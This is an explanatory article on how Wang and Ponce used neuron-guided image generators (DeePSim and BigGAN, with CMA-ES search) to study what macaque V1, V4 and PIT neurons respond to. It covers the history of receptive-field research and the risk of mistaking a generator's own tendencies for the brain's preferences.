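# How Kempner Institute researchers used generative AI to find what visual neurons respond to

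## What it means to ask what a visual neuron prefers

Neurons in the visual cortex, the region at the back of the brain that processes signals from the eyes, respond far more strongly to some images than to others. Since the 1950s neuroscientists have tried to work out which images excite which neurons, mostly by showing pictures to an animal and recording the neurons' electrical activity. In March 2026 two Harvard researchers, Binxu Wang and Carlos Ponce, described an experiment that used the activity of neurons in macaque monkeys to determine which pictures a computer made next.

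Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, used two image generators, trained networks that turn a list of numbers into an image. One mostly makes texture-like patterns, and the other makes photograph-like pictures of objects. Neurons in V1 and V4, two earlier stages of the brain's object-recognition pathway, steered the texture generator more successfully than the object generator, while neurons in a later stage, PIT, steered both about equally well. The two images that excited the same neuron often looked quite different overall but shared some local detail, such as a curved edge. PIT neurons favoured textures at the start of their response and objects later. Wang and Ponce use "alignment" to mean how easily a neuron's firing can steer a given generator, a meaning unrelated to aligning AI systems with human values.

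*Nature Neuroscience* received the manuscript from Wang and Ponce on 17 May 2024, accepted it on 9 January 2026 and published it online on 10 March 2026. Wang and Ponce (2024) had posted an earlier version, *Neural Dynamics of Object Manifold Alignment in the Ventral Stream*, on the preprint server bioRxiv in June 2024. Harvard's Kempner Institute for the Study of Natural and Artificial Intelligence announced the article the day it came out in a plain-language account by John (2026), *Kempner Researchers Harness Generative AI to Reveal What Neurons “Want”*. Wang was then a research fellow at the institute; the fellowship ended in September 2026, according to the Kempner Institute (2026). Ponce, Wang's former doctoral adviser, is an assistant professor of neurobiology at Harvard Medical School.

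### Firing rates and recording sites

John's title puts "want" in quotation marks because a neuron has no wishes. When neuroscientists say that a neuron wants or prefers image A over image B, they mean that it fires more in response to A than to B. The stronger response doesn't show whether the monkey likes A, or even what the monkey recognises in it.

A neuron fires by producing spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons use to signal to one another, and its firing rate is the number of spikes it produces per second. The rate is rarely zero. In 1972 Gross, Rocha-Miranda and Bender reported in *Visual Properties of Neurons in Inferotemporal Cortex of the Macaque* that every neuron they recorded in that region fired spontaneously, almost always at between 1 and 30 spikes per second, so a response to a picture is a change from this background. Wang and Ponce scored each image by the mean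 firing rate between 50 and 200 milliseconds after it appeared. A neuron firing at 40 spikes per second produces only six spikes in that time, so one showing of an image gives a rough estimate, and any conclusion about preference has to rest on many showings.

Equating preference with more firing also leaves out neurons that respond by firing less. Gross and colleagues found that a fifth of the neurons that responded to visual stimuli in area TE, the main part of inferotemporal cortex, did so only by firing more slowly. Searching for the images that raise firing the most reveals little about such cells.

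A signal attributed to "a neuron" may come from several cells, because an electrode sits in dense tissue and picks up spikes from more than one at once. Experimenters separate the sources by the shape and timing of the spikes, with varying success. Wang and Ponce graded each signal from 1, where they were confident of a single neuron, to 5, a blend of several cells, which physiologists call multi-unit activity or "hash". They use "site" for any signal source on this scale, and most of their sites were multi-unit. In the two monkeys that supplied the main comparison, they recorded from 87 electrode locations, using 51 only once and returning to one of them nine times.

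The "neuron" in accounts of this work is usually a small cluster of neighbours. A cluster that responds to two unrelated pictures might therefore contain two cells with different preferences. This is less likely where neighbouring cells behave alike, as they often do in the cortex. David Hubel, who founded the modern study of the visual cortex with Torsten Wiesel, describes an early example in *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978* (1981). He recalls recording three cells at once and finding that all three responded to lines of the same orientation, though he and Wiesel did not recognise what this meant at the time.

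### From V1 to PIT

The study covers three areas along the ventral stream, the pathway that primates depend on to recognise objects. V1, the primary visual cortex, is the first cortical stage and sits at the back of the brain. V4 lies further forward, and PIT, the posterior inferotemporal cortex, lies further forward still, at the rear of the inferotemporal cortex. Gross and colleagues cite experiments in which monkeys that had lost the inferotemporal cortex on both sides became very poor at learning to tell visual patterns apart, although their acuity was normal and they had no blind areas in their visual field.

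The stages also differ in how much of the scene each neuron covers. A neuron's receptive field is the part of the visual field in which a stimulus can change its firing. Stimuli outside it have little or no effect on the firing rate, so Wang and Ponce mapped the receptive field of their chosen site before each session and placed the images accordingly. Using the same equipment, and often the same animals, Gross and colleagues found V1 fields smaller than one square degree, roughly the area of a little fingertip at arm's length. The median was 69 square degrees near the inferior occipital sulcus, a groove behind the site where Wang and Ponce later implanted their PIT electrodes. In area TE it was 409 square degrees, equivalent to a square about 20 degrees on a side, and every field in the inferotemporal sample included or touched the centre of gaze.

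A V1 neuron can respond only to what falls within a tiny window, usually a bit of edge or surface. A PIT neuron's window is large enough to take in a whole object, but we can't tell from the firing rate alone whether the neuron is responding to the whole object or to one small part of it. Much of the argument about what visual neurons prefer stems from this ambiguity.

### Pictures that experimenters chose

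Hubel and Wiesel began recording from the visual cortex of cats at Johns Hopkins in 1958. Their senior colleague Stephen Kuffler had shown that cells in the retina respond well to small spots of light, so they planned to try the same spots on the cortex. This failed for about a month because, as Hubel recalls, the cortical cells did not respond to spots or rings. Then they managed to record from one cell for nine hours. After three or four hours without a response, the cell responded weakly and inconsistently, then fired in a rapid burst as they pushed a glass slide bearing a black dot into the projector. It was responding to the faint, straight shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, not to the dot, and it fired only when the shadow was within a narrow range of orientations. In his Nobel lecture, Hubel described this as "what the cell wanted."

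In the cells they named simple, the receptive field divides into parallel strips, and light on one strip raises the firing rate while light on its neighbour lowers it. This layout predicts that the cell will respond best to a line or edge whose borders match those of the strips. It also predicts that uniform light, or a line at right angles to the strips, will fail because it covers both kinds of strip and the effects cancel. Complex cells respond to a line of the right orientation almost anywhere in the field. A further group, perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of V1 cells, responds less once the line grows beyond a certain length.

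None of this is in dispute. "Our predecessors in the field weren't wrong," Wang says in John's account, while adding that the new work shows far more variation among neurons than they had found. Hubel and Wiesel had tested cortical neurons with spots because spots had worked in the retina, and they found the effective stimulus only because their glass slide happened to have a straight edge. Once they knew that lines mattered, they could vary orientation, position and length by hand until they had covered most of the possibilities. For neurons further along the visual pathway, researchers had no such short list of features to vary.

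Gross and colleagues started on the inferotemporal cortex with light stimuli, such as bright slits, and introduced dark cardboard cutouts, coloured stimuli and irregular or "highly complex" ones only after several experiments. In the early sessions they often needed a computer to average the responses before they could plot a receptive field. Later they could plot nearly every field by listening to the spikes on a loudspeaker. The team credited most of this improvement to keeping the anaesthetised animals' brains in a more wakeful state. The new stimuli also helped, but the team had to learn during the experiments which ones were worth showing.

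Desimone, Albright and colleagues (1984) carried out a broader survey, *Stimulus-selective properties of inferior temporal neurons in the macaque*. They tested inferotemporal neurons with bars, edges and models of flowers, snakes, hands and faces, and when a neuron responded, they tried to isolate the feature responsible. Many of the responsive neurons responded to practically everything. The more selective ones often depended on the shape, colour or texture of a stimulus, and the researchers concluded that most of the neurons did not look like detectors of complex objects. However, a separate population responded selectively to faces and to particular arrangements of facial features.

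These "face neurons" are the best case for using hand-picked pictures. The effect is large. *The impact of stimulus size and orientation on individual face coding* sets out a common criterion, by which a neuron qualifies if it responds at least twice as strongly to faces as to other objects of similar shape. Other laboratories have repeatedly found such cells, so an experimenter who guesses well can evidently discover something real this way.

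Even here, the label is stronger than the test justified. In the experiments in *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face*, face-selective neurons did not respond to certain objects shown alone, but fired robustly when the same objects were placed above a body, where a head would be. More recently, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* that face-selective cells first respond to a face with a general code that applies to all kinds of objects, and switch to a face-specific code only after about 100 milliseconds. Grace Lindsay, a neuroscientist at New York University who was not involved in that study, argues in The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026) that the field should give up strict definitions in which a cell has one fixed response to select stimuli.

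### Why "cat neuron" is a trap

In John's account, Wang says that if a neuron fires in response to a picture of a cat, "it's tempting to call it a 'cat neuron.'" The label can be useful, but it can also mislead in two ways.

One risk in looking for a neuron's preferred stimulus is missing it altogether. An experimenter who shows a hundred pictures learns which of them excites the neuron most, but can't tell from the data whether some other picture would have doubled the response. Testing every possible picture would take too long. Wang and Ponce showed each image for 100 milliseconds with a gap of 150, which allows at most four images a second. Even if the only possible pictures were eight-by-eight grids of black and white squares, there would be 2<sup>64</sup> of them, and showing them all at that pace would take about 146 billion years. Any real experiment can therefore show only a tiny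 fraction of the possible images, and when people choose which ones to show, they choose things that people have names for.

The other mistake is to misread a response that the experimenter did find. A picture of a cat contains fur, a rounded outline and two dark spots side by side, among other things. A neuron that responds to any one of these will respond to the cat, and probably to the next cat too, so showing more cats won't reveal which feature matters. The experimenter can take the picture apart, as Desimone and colleagues tried to do, but has to think of a feature before testing for it. Wang and Ponce suspect that people are bad at this, because someone who looks at a whole object or a crowded scene can no longer pick out its local parts.

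Labels for what a neuron prefers can be badly wrong, as an example from Wang and Ponce shows. They recorded neurons' responses to randomly sampled photographs and ranked the photographs by response. The photographs at the top of such a ranking mostly have little to do with one another in meaning. A single neuron might respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. If the set had included the centipede but not the truck or the bridge, researchers might have described the neuron as selective for insect-like animals. Even in V1, where textbooks describe neurons as tuned to oriented contours, neurons often respond more to particular natural photographs, for reasons that are not obvious to the eye.

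One hypothesis, which Wang and Ponce take up from earlier work, is that the neuron responds to pictures of a centipede, a truck and a bridge because all three contain a "critical feature" smaller than any object. That feature might be a row of similar parts along a straight body, though guesses of this kind have misled people before. The neuron may instead respond to several unrelated things, with no feature common to all three pictures. A larger collection of photographs would not easily separate these possibilities, because each photograph contains many other features.

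Wang and Ponce instead used the neuron's firing rate to choose the next pictures, as Ponce and other colleagues had first done with a single generator in 2019. A computer generates a batch of images, ranks them by the neuron's response, and makes the next batch resemble those that ranked highest, so nobody has to guess the feature in advance. Somebody still has to choose the generator, however, and the search can find only images that the generator is able to make. A network that always draws objects will produce an object even for a neuron that responds only to a curved edge, which is a strong reason to run the same search with a second network that tends to produce different kinds of images.

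## The two image generators and how they differ

The experiment used DeePSim, which Ponce's group had used before, to generate textures, and Wang and Ponce added BigGAN to generate objects. Both networks date from the 2010s and are free to download. Both produce sharp images because of adversarial training, in which two networks train against each other.

### From a list of numbers to a picture

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, has two parts. The generator, G, turns a list of numbers, z, into an image, so that image = G(z). The discriminator, D, takes an image and returns a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the image is a real photograph. Training adjusts D so that photographs score higher and generated images lower, and adjusts G so that generated images score higher. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural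 Image Synthesis*, give the original form of the objective:

min<sub>G</sub> max<sub>D</sub> E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a photograph from the training set, z is a random list of numbers, and E means the average over many draws of x or z. The first term is largest when D scores photographs near 1, and the second is largest when D scores generated images near 0. Training D therefore increases the sum, while training G decreases it.

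The discriminator has no role once training ends. The generator's internal settings then stay fixed, so the only way to get a different image is to change z. During the experiment, a separate search program chooses new values of z. The generator learns nothing, although John describes it as gradually learning a neuron's preferences.

The list z is the latent code, and the latent space is the set of all possible codes. If a code had only two numbers, the latent space would be a flat sheet with a picture at every point. Real codes are much longer, but a small step still usually changes the picture only a little, and a path between two codes gradually turns one picture into another. This makes a search practical. A colour image 256 pixels on a side has 196,608 values, and most combinations of them look like static. BigGAN makes an image of that size from 256 numbers. The drawback is that most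 possible images have no code.

### How each generator learned to make images

Brock and colleagues trained BigGAN on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs sorted into 1,000 object classes. During training, the generator received an object class along with random numbers. In the version Wang and Ponce used, 128 numbers specify the class and another 128, called the noise vector, specify everything else. Each ImageNet class has its own list of 128 numbers, but researchers can also search between these lists to produce blends of two kinds of object. Changing the noise vector alters features such as the viewing angle and orientation. Brock and colleagues found that keeping the noise values close to zero improved individual pictures but made them less varied.

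DeePSim learned a different task. The name comes from "deep perceptual similarity metrics", a training method that Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, proposed as a cure for blurry images. They began with AlexNet, a network that recognises objects in photographs. One of its later layers, known as fc6, describes each photograph with 4,096 numbers, and they trained a generator to rebuild the photograph from that description. The training minimised a weighted sum of three errors:

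L = λ<sub>feat</sub>L<sub>feat</sub> + λ<sub>adv</sub>L<sub>adv</sub> + λ<sub>img</sub>L<sub>img</sub>

The last term compares the rebuilt image with the original pixel by pixel. On its own it produces blurry images, because fc6 doesn't record exactly where every detail was, and the generator minimises the error by averaging the possible positions. Dosovitskiy and Brox give the example of zebra stripes, where a plain grey image has half the pixel error of a perfect set of stripes shifted by one stripe. The first term therefore compares the two images by the features that a recognition network extracts from them. The middle term is adversarial, as in a GAN, and penalises images that a discriminator can distinguish from photographs. Without it, the reconstructions were very noisy.

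*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) then used this generator to find images that strongly activate single units of artificial networks, and Wang and Ponce used the same model. Nguyen and colleagues call such generators "close to, but not true, generative models". DeePSim was trained only on codes that came from photographs, so its training doesn't specify how to draw a random code, as BigGAN's does. The codes from photographs contain no negative numbers, because the layer replaces negative values with zero. Wang and Ponce drew their random DeePSim codes from a bell curve centred on zero, so about half the numbers were negative. Such codes lie outside anything used in training, which probably helps to explain why a network that can rebuild photographs produces swirls and patches when its code is random.

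### Measuring the difference

To compare the generators' typical output, Wang and Ponce used the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced as a measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones. It compares two collections of images, not two single images. Every image passes through Inception, a recognition network trained on ImageNet, which reduces it to a list of features. The calculation then summarises each collection by the average of its features, m, and by a table of how the features vary together, C:

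FID = ‖m<sub>1</sub> − m<sub>2</sub>‖<sup>2</sup> + Tr(C<sub>1</sub> + C<sub>2</sub> − 2(C<sub>1</sub>C<sub>2</sub>)<sup>1/2</sup>)

Tr stands for the sum of a table's diagonal entries. Two collections with the same averages and variation have an FID of zero, and FID has no upper limit. Heusel and colleagues checked that FID rose steadily as they blurred or swirled photographs or covered parts of them with black rectangles. Wang and Ponce compared 50,000 images from each generator with ImageNet photographs, and included other photograph collections and plain noise for comparison.

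| Images compared with ImageNet | FID |
|---|---|
| BigGAN, using the real ImageNet classes | about 10 |
| THINGS (photographs of objects) | 21.8 |
| COCO (photographs of everyday scenes) | 43.6 |
| BigGAN, using random class numbers | about 44 |
| DeePSim, using random codes | about 197 |
| Pink noise | about 380 |
| White noise | about 416 |

By FID, BigGAN's images were closer to ImageNet than the real photographs in THINGS and COCO were. FID therefore measures resemblance to a particular collection, here the one BigGAN trained on, rather than realism in general. The score also depends on how the experimenter draws the codes, as the two rows for BigGAN show. DeePSim's score of 197 is for images from random codes, and a search guided by a neuron's firing soon moves away from such images.

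For a more direct test, Wang and Ponce ran YOLOv8, a program that locates objects in photographs, on the same number of images and recorded how often it found at least one object and how confident it was. The results for BigGAN and ImageNet were very similar, but YOLOv8 found objects in far fewer of DeePSim's images. The generators' images also differed in simpler properties, including contrast, colour, sharpness and symmetry, so a neuron could fire more for one generator's images for a reason unrelated to whether they contain objects.

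To test what each generator can make, rather than what it tends to make, Wang and Ponce took 101 random photographs from the EcoSet collection and searched each latent space for the code whose image came closest to each photograph. They used Adam, a standard algorithm that adjusts the code in small steps, to reduce the pixel error over 401 steps. The median pixel correlation between each photograph and its reconstruction was 0.89 for DeePSim and 0.60 for BigGAN. BigGAN often got the overall colour right but put a single human-like figure in the middle of the picture, whatever the photograph showed.

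The test favoured DeePSim because Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained it to rebuild photographs, partly by reducing pixel error, while BigGAN's training doesn't compare its images with particular photographs. A better search might also have narrowed the gap. In *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and Its Applications*, Wang and Ponce (2021) had used a stronger method for fitting BigGAN to photographs, which alternates Adam with an evolutionary search. Pixel error is also a poor guide to whether two pictures look alike, as the zebra example shows. The value of 0.60 may therefore understate BigGAN's range, but these limitations less easily explain the unwanted figures in the middle of its reconstructions.

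DeePSim can produce more kinds of image than BigGAN, including some far from its training data, such as photographs with scrambled parts or inverted colours. However, it seldom produces a convincing object unless it is guided towards one. BigGAN produces convincing objects without guidance, but it can't easily make a picture that has no object in it.

### Texture, object and manifold as loose terms

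Wang and Ponce chose "texture" and "object" as accessible labels for what the generators tend to produce, and they note that DeePSim can make more structured objects with the right guidance. The abstract of their 2024 preprint said that DeePSim captures "local image patterns", without calling it a texture generator. The "texture" label can mislead. When Nguyen and colleagues searched DeePSim's latent space for images that activated a network's "candle" or "lawn mower" unit, they got recognisable candles and lawn mowers. They also found that generators built on earlier layers of the recognition network tended to fill the image with repeated fragments, whereas fc6, the layer behind DeePSim, gave much more coherent pictures. BigGAN's objects also come with textures such as fur and grass.

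The term "manifold", in the title of the 2026 article, is also used loosely. A manifold is a smooth surface, possibly curved and with many dimensions, on which each small region has coordinates that identify every point uniquely. Latitude and longitude work this way over most of the globe but fail at the poles, where changing the longitude doesn't change the location. Latent codes fail in the same way, and much more widely. Wang and Ponce sampled 1,000 points in each generator's latent space and found directions in both spaces in which a full step barely changed the pixels and made no visible difference to the picture. Many different codes therefore produce effectively the same image.

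Wang and Ponce had studied such directions in their 2021 paper. For a small change δ to a code z, they approximated the squared difference between the two images as

d<sup>2</sup>(z, z + δ) ≈ δ<sup>T</sup>Hδ

where H is a table of numbers computed from the generator. The difference d comes from a measure of visual similarity that approximates human judgements. The eigenvectors of H are directions in latent space, and the matching eigenvalues give the rate at which the image changes along each one. In BigGAN these rates spanned more than six orders of magnitude. The fastest directions in its noise space turned an animal's head or changed its size, and slower ones altered the background or shading. Wang and Ponce then asked 185 people to look at images from BigGAN and three other generators. Only 48.5 per cent reported any change along the slowest directions, compared with 93.5 per cent along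 the fastest, even though the steps along the fastest were five to ten times smaller.

DeePSim's latent space has the same uneven structure, although that survey did not include it. About 500 directions account for nearly all the variation in its images. When Wang and Ponce searched only those 500, they activated the units of an artificial network as strongly as when they searched all 4,096. The code lengths of 4,096 and 256 therefore exaggerate how much larger DeePSim's space is. Distances between codes are also unreliable, so when Wang and Ponce later measured tuning curves, they spaced their images by visual difference.

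### Why one generator is not enough

An image generator's tendencies can be mistaken for information from the brain. The clearest demonstration comes from attempts to reconstruct what people see from brain scans, where one program translates brain activity into image features and a generator turns those features into a picture. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) examined two such methods whose realistic results had attracted wide attention. For one method, they shuffled the brain data so that it no longer carried information about the pictures people had seen. They then generated five images for each picture and kept the best match, as the method's developers had done, and still obtained convincing reconstructions.

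Part of the explanation was that the test pictures closely resembled the training pictures and fell into about 40 groups, such as giraffes, skiing and aeroplanes. On a second set of brain data without that overlap, both methods produced realistic pictures even when the person had been looking at a simple geometric shape. Shirakawa and colleagues also gave the generators the exact features of the target picture, instead of features predicted from brain activity. The results had the right subject but did not look like the target, so even a perfect reading of the brain would not have produced a faithful picture. The researchers concluded that the methods mostly sorted brain activity into familiar categories, and the generator made up the remaining detail.

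Two newer papers generalise the warning. According to *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct mental images, the output drifts towards the generator's typical picture of a category as it depends less on the brain data, and standard quality measures may not reveal this. In *Phantom Evidence*, Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) calculate how strongly a convincing picture supports a method by dividing the probability of a convincing result when the method works by the probability of one when it doesn't. Suppose a working method convinces viewers 90 per cent of the time, and viewers think a failed one would do so by luck once in a million attempts. They will then treat a convincing picture as evidence of 900,000 to 1. If the generator's range is so narrow that a failed method actually convinces them once in 50 attempts, the true ratio is 45 to 1.

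By the same reasoning, a BigGAN search that ends with a picture of a bird is weak evidence that the neuron prefers birds. However, unlike brain-scan reconstructions, these searches test every generated image by showing it to the monkey and recording the neuron's response. The researchers therefore know when an image increased firing, but not which parts of it caused the increase and which parts the generator tends to produce anyway.

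Using a second generator with different tendencies helps to separate a neuron's preferences from those tendencies. If a feature appears in both the DeePSim and BigGAN images for the same neuron, the tendencies of one generator alone can't easily explain it. Wang and Ponce cite Shirakawa and colleagues when they recommend using several generators, and Yukiyasu Kamitani, the senior researcher on that study, was one of the reviewers of their article. Using both generators doesn't fully solve the problem, because both learned from ImageNet and may share its biases. Kamitani and Shirakawa make the general point that results from a shared source are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The two generators differ in architecture and training as well as in the images they make, and these differences matter for explaining why brain areas respond to them differently.

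Wang and Ponce name diffusion models as the next step because they now dominate image generation. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps, whereas a GAN makes its image in a single pass from a short code. This makes GANs convenient for an experiment that needs a new batch of images while the animal waits, and Wang and Ponce had already mapped the latent spaces of both DeePSim and BigGAN. They advise choosing future generators for the length of the code and how smoothly the image changes with it, as well as for image quality. A search can't steadily increase a neuron's firing if small changes to the code produce unrelated pictures. They also want the kinds of images a generator tends to make to suit what is already known about the neurons. More realistic pictures would not solve the problem that Shirakawa and colleagues found, since both of the methods they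 criticised used diffusion models.

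## How a neuron's firing steers the images, step by step

In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* (2019), Ponce, Xiao and colleagues used the firing of neurons in the visual cortex of macaques to select the images DeePSim made next. They built on work by Charles Connor and his colleagues, who had used neurons' responses in the same way to refine computer-generated shapes. DeePSim can generate far more than shapes, so the search could arrive at a colour, a texture or something like a face even if no one had thought to test for it.

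### The 2019 experiment and XDream

Each experiment began with 40 codes that produced blurry grey textures. A monkey looked at a dot in the middle of a screen while the images appeared one by one over the recorded neuron's receptive field. The score for each image was the neuron's firing rate between 70 and 200 milliseconds after the image appeared, minus its baseline rate in the first 60 milliseconds.

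A genetic algorithm then produced the next 40 codes, treating the 4,096 numbers in each code like genes. It kept the ten highest-scoring codes unchanged and made 30 new ones by combining pairs of parent codes, favoring those with higher scores. Each new code took three-quarters of its numbers from one parent and a quarter from the other, and each number had a one-in-four chance of a small random change. The cycle ran for up to 250 rounds over one to three hours, depending on how long the monkey was willing to keep looking at the dot.

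Ponce and colleagues ran 46 of these experiments on the inferotemporal cortex of six monkeys. The response to the generated images changed significantly in 45 of them, and the average increase ranged from 25 to 84 spikes per second across animals. They also showed a fixed set of reference images throughout, including faces, places and line drawings. Responses to these stayed level or fell slightly, so the neurons had not simply become more excitable. The strongest response to a generated image was significantly higher than the strongest response to a reference image in 24 experiments and significantly lower in one. The difference was not significant in the other 21.

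Three separate experiments on one neuron in PIT, two of them on different days from the first, produced much the same picture. It showed a brown object, topped by a smaller round pink or brown region with several dark spots, against a plain background. Two days after the first experiment, the researchers tested the neuron with 2,550 natural images, and five of the ten that excited it most showed the head and torso of a monkey. The images generated from a site in another animal somewhat resembled a person in a protective mask and gown. That site responded slightly more to photographs of an animal-care worker who visited the monkeys daily in this clothing.

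Such resemblances are open to interpretation, so the team also tried the method in V1, where they could check the result against a known property. To measure which line orientations excited each site, they mixed striped patterns in with the generated images. They also analysed the orientations in the part of the generated images that fell inside the site's receptive field. The orientation profiles from the stripes and the generated images had an average correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.01 when the researchers shuffled the data.

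The team called the method XDream, short for "extending DeepDream with real-time evolution for activation maximization". DeepDream is an older technique for finding images that excite parts of an artificial network, but it requires knowing the strength of the network's connections. Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, released the software as open source and tested it on artificial networks, where they could compare its images with more than 1.4 million photographs. One test used a unit that had learned to detect goldfish. The best of 10,000 random photographs gave an activation of 30.67, and the best photograph in the whole collection gave 40.55. After 10,000 presentations, XDream produced an image that gave 72.42.

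Xiao and Kreiman caution that even the best image doesn't fully describe what a neuron does, because it doesn't separate the features that matter from those that make no difference. The generator can also add features of its own. Some of the 2019 images contained a patch of the same shape to the right of centre, which also appeared in simulated experiments with no monkey. Ponce and colleagues identified the patch as an easily spotted fault in the generator.

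For the 2026 experiment, Wang and Ponce added BigGAN and ran searches with both generators side by side, guided by the same recording site. They also replaced the genetic algorithm with a more efficient one.

### One session with two generators

The monkeys had arrays of fine electrodes permanently implanted in V1, V4 and PIT, each with 16 to 32 working electrodes. At the start of each day, the researchers sorted the signals, mapped the receptive fields and picked one site that responded to images as the driver site. Only the driver site's firing affected which images came next.

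The monkey sat 58 centimetres from a screen and looked at a small dot, earning drops of fluid for keeping its gaze within about a degree of it. It did not have to recognise or judge anything. Three to five images appeared in each trial. Wang and Ponce started each generator from 30 codes with values close to zero, and then repeated the following steps:

1. Each generator turns its current codes into images.
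2. The screen shows every image once, for 100 milliseconds, followed by a blank of 150 milliseconds.
3. A computer records the driver site's mean firing rate between 50 and 200 milliseconds after each image appears. This is the image's score.
4. Two separate search programs, one for each generator, receive their own codes and scores and propose a new set of codes.

The researchers call each pass through these steps a generation or block, and a whole run of passes an evolution. A session lasted between 10 and 60 generations and ended when the responses stopped rising. The researchers also mixed in ten reference images that never changed, to check that the recording stayed stable.

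Mixing the two generators' images within a session matters because a monkey's attention wanders and electrodes pick up slightly different signals over time. If all the BigGAN images had come after all the DeePSim images, the monkey's tiredness could have made BigGAN's objects look less effective. Wang and Ponce describe the mixing as random interleaving in their results and as alternating blocks in their methods. Either would spread slow changes over both generators, though random interleaving does so more thoroughly.

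The images take little time to show. A session of 30 rounds, with 30 images from each generator per round and 250 milliseconds per image, needs

30 × 2 × 30 × 0.25 s = 450 s

or seven and a half minutes, before reference images and breaks. A real session takes considerably longer. In an earlier account of experiments with one generator, Wang and Ponce (2022), in *High-performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuron Control*, put the usual length at 20 to 40 minutes for 1,000 to 3,000 images. At four images a second, the display alone would take between 4 and 13 minutes. The rest presumably goes on pauses between trials and on moments when the monkey looks away.

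### Why the search has no gradient to follow

The search program has a few thousand measurements, each of them noisy, with which to find a good code among those in a space of 256 or 4,096 dimensions. If f(I) is the site's average response to image I, and G(z) is the image that the generator makes from code z, then showing the image once gives a response

r = f(G(z)) + ε

where ε is the random variation in firing from one showing to the next. The aim is to find the code z for which f(G(z)) is largest.

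For a unit in an artificial network, a programmer can calculate the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the code would raise the response fastest. The calculation works backwards through the network using the strength of every connection, and nobody knows those strengths for a monkey's visual cortex. Measuring the gradient instead would be slow, because changing each of DeePSim's 4,096 numbers in turn and showing each resulting image once would take 17 minutes of display time per step. Most of the differences in response would also be smaller than the noise.

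Xiao and Kreiman tested a method that estimates the gradient from small trial changes. On some layers of artificial networks, it outperformed the genetic algorithm when the responses contained no noise. When they added noise like that of real neurons, it did worse on every layer they tested and often failed to find good images. The genetic algorithm worked much better with noise. Even when a good image produced only about five spikes, the algorithm found images that produced stronger responses than any photograph in the collection for around half of the units, except in the deepest layer.

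### How CMA-ES proposes new codes

The 2026 experiment used CMA-ES, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. It keeps a description of a cloud of promising codes and draws every new code from that cloud, whereas the genetic algorithm breeds individual codes. The description consists of the cloud's centre, m; its overall size, σ, also called the step size; and its shape, C. C is the covariance matrix, a table of numbers that specifies how far the cloud extends in each direction.

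Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, sets out the formulas for each round. The program first draws λ new codes:

z<sub>k</sub> = m + σ N(0, C),  for k = 1, …, λ

N(0, C) stands for a random draw from a bell-shaped distribution with shape C. After the screen has shown the images, the program ranks the codes by score. (Hansen's version looks for the lowest score, so for firing rates the order has to be reversed.) It keeps the best μ codes, usually about half of them, and moves the centre to their weighted average:

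m<sub>new</sub> = w<sub>1</sub>z<sub>(1)</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>z<sub>(2)</sub> + … + w<sub>μ</sub>z<sub>(μ)</sub>

Here z<sub>(1)</sub> is the code with the highest score, z<sub>(2)</sub> the next, and so on. The weights w add up to 1, and the best codes get the largest weights. Averaging over several codes limits the damage when a poor image scores well by luck. Finally, the program stretches the cloud in the directions that have just worked:

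C<sub>new</sub> = (1 − c)C + c Σ w<sub>i</sub>y<sub>i</sub>y<sub>i</sub><sup>T</sup>,  where y<sub>i</sub> = (z<sub>(i)</sub> − m)/σ

Each y<sub>i</sub> is the step from the old centre to one of the selected codes, and c, the learning rate, sets how much weight the new steps get relative to the old shape. The full algorithm also tracks the direction of travel over several rounds and uses it to adjust C and σ.

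A code with only two numbers makes this easier to follow. Suppose that the cloud is centred on (0, 0), that σ is 1, and that the cloud is equally wide in all directions. The program draws four codes, and a made-up neuron responds as follows:

| Code | Firing rate (spikes per second) |
|---|---|
| (1.2, 0.9) | 40 |
| (0.6, 1.2) | 34 |
| (−0.9, 0.3) | 22 |
| (0.3, −1.2) | 20 |

The program keeps the top two and gives them weights of 2/3 and 1/3. The first number of the new centre is 2/3 × 1.2 + 1/3 × 0.6 = 1.0, and the second is 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 1.2 = 1.0, so the centre moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1). With a learning rate of 0.5, the new shape is

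C<sub>new</sub> = [1.04, 0.48; 0.48, 1.01]

where the semicolon separates the two rows of the table. The two entries of 0.48 were zero before. They mean that the two numbers in a code now tend to rise and fall together, which makes the cloud about 1.7 times as long in the diagonal direction as it is across. The next four codes will therefore probably lie further up or down the diagonal along which the centre has just moved.

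### What happens in 4,096 dimensions

The reshaping step gives CMA-ES its name, but it has little effect when the codes are as long as DeePSim's. Hansen recommends a learning rate for this step that shrinks with the square of the number of dimensions. This rule would give 0.45 in the example above, but less than a millionth for DeePSim's 4,096 dimensions and 30 codes per round. Wang and Ponce confirmed this in their 2022 study by running the algorithm on units of an artificial network. In the version they also used in monkeys, the cloud was still almost perfectly round after 75 rounds, and its variance was less than 0.02 per cent greater in its widest direction than in its narrowest.

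Instead, the search benefited from staying local and taking progressively finer steps. In those simulations the step size σ fell only from 3.0 to about 2.3, but the codes grew longer as the centre moved away from its starting point. A step of a given size changes the direction of a long code less than that of a short one, and in DeePSim the direction largely determines the pattern in the picture. The average angle between two codes from the same round fell from 90 degrees to about 29, so the pictures in a round were very different at first and variations on one picture by the end.

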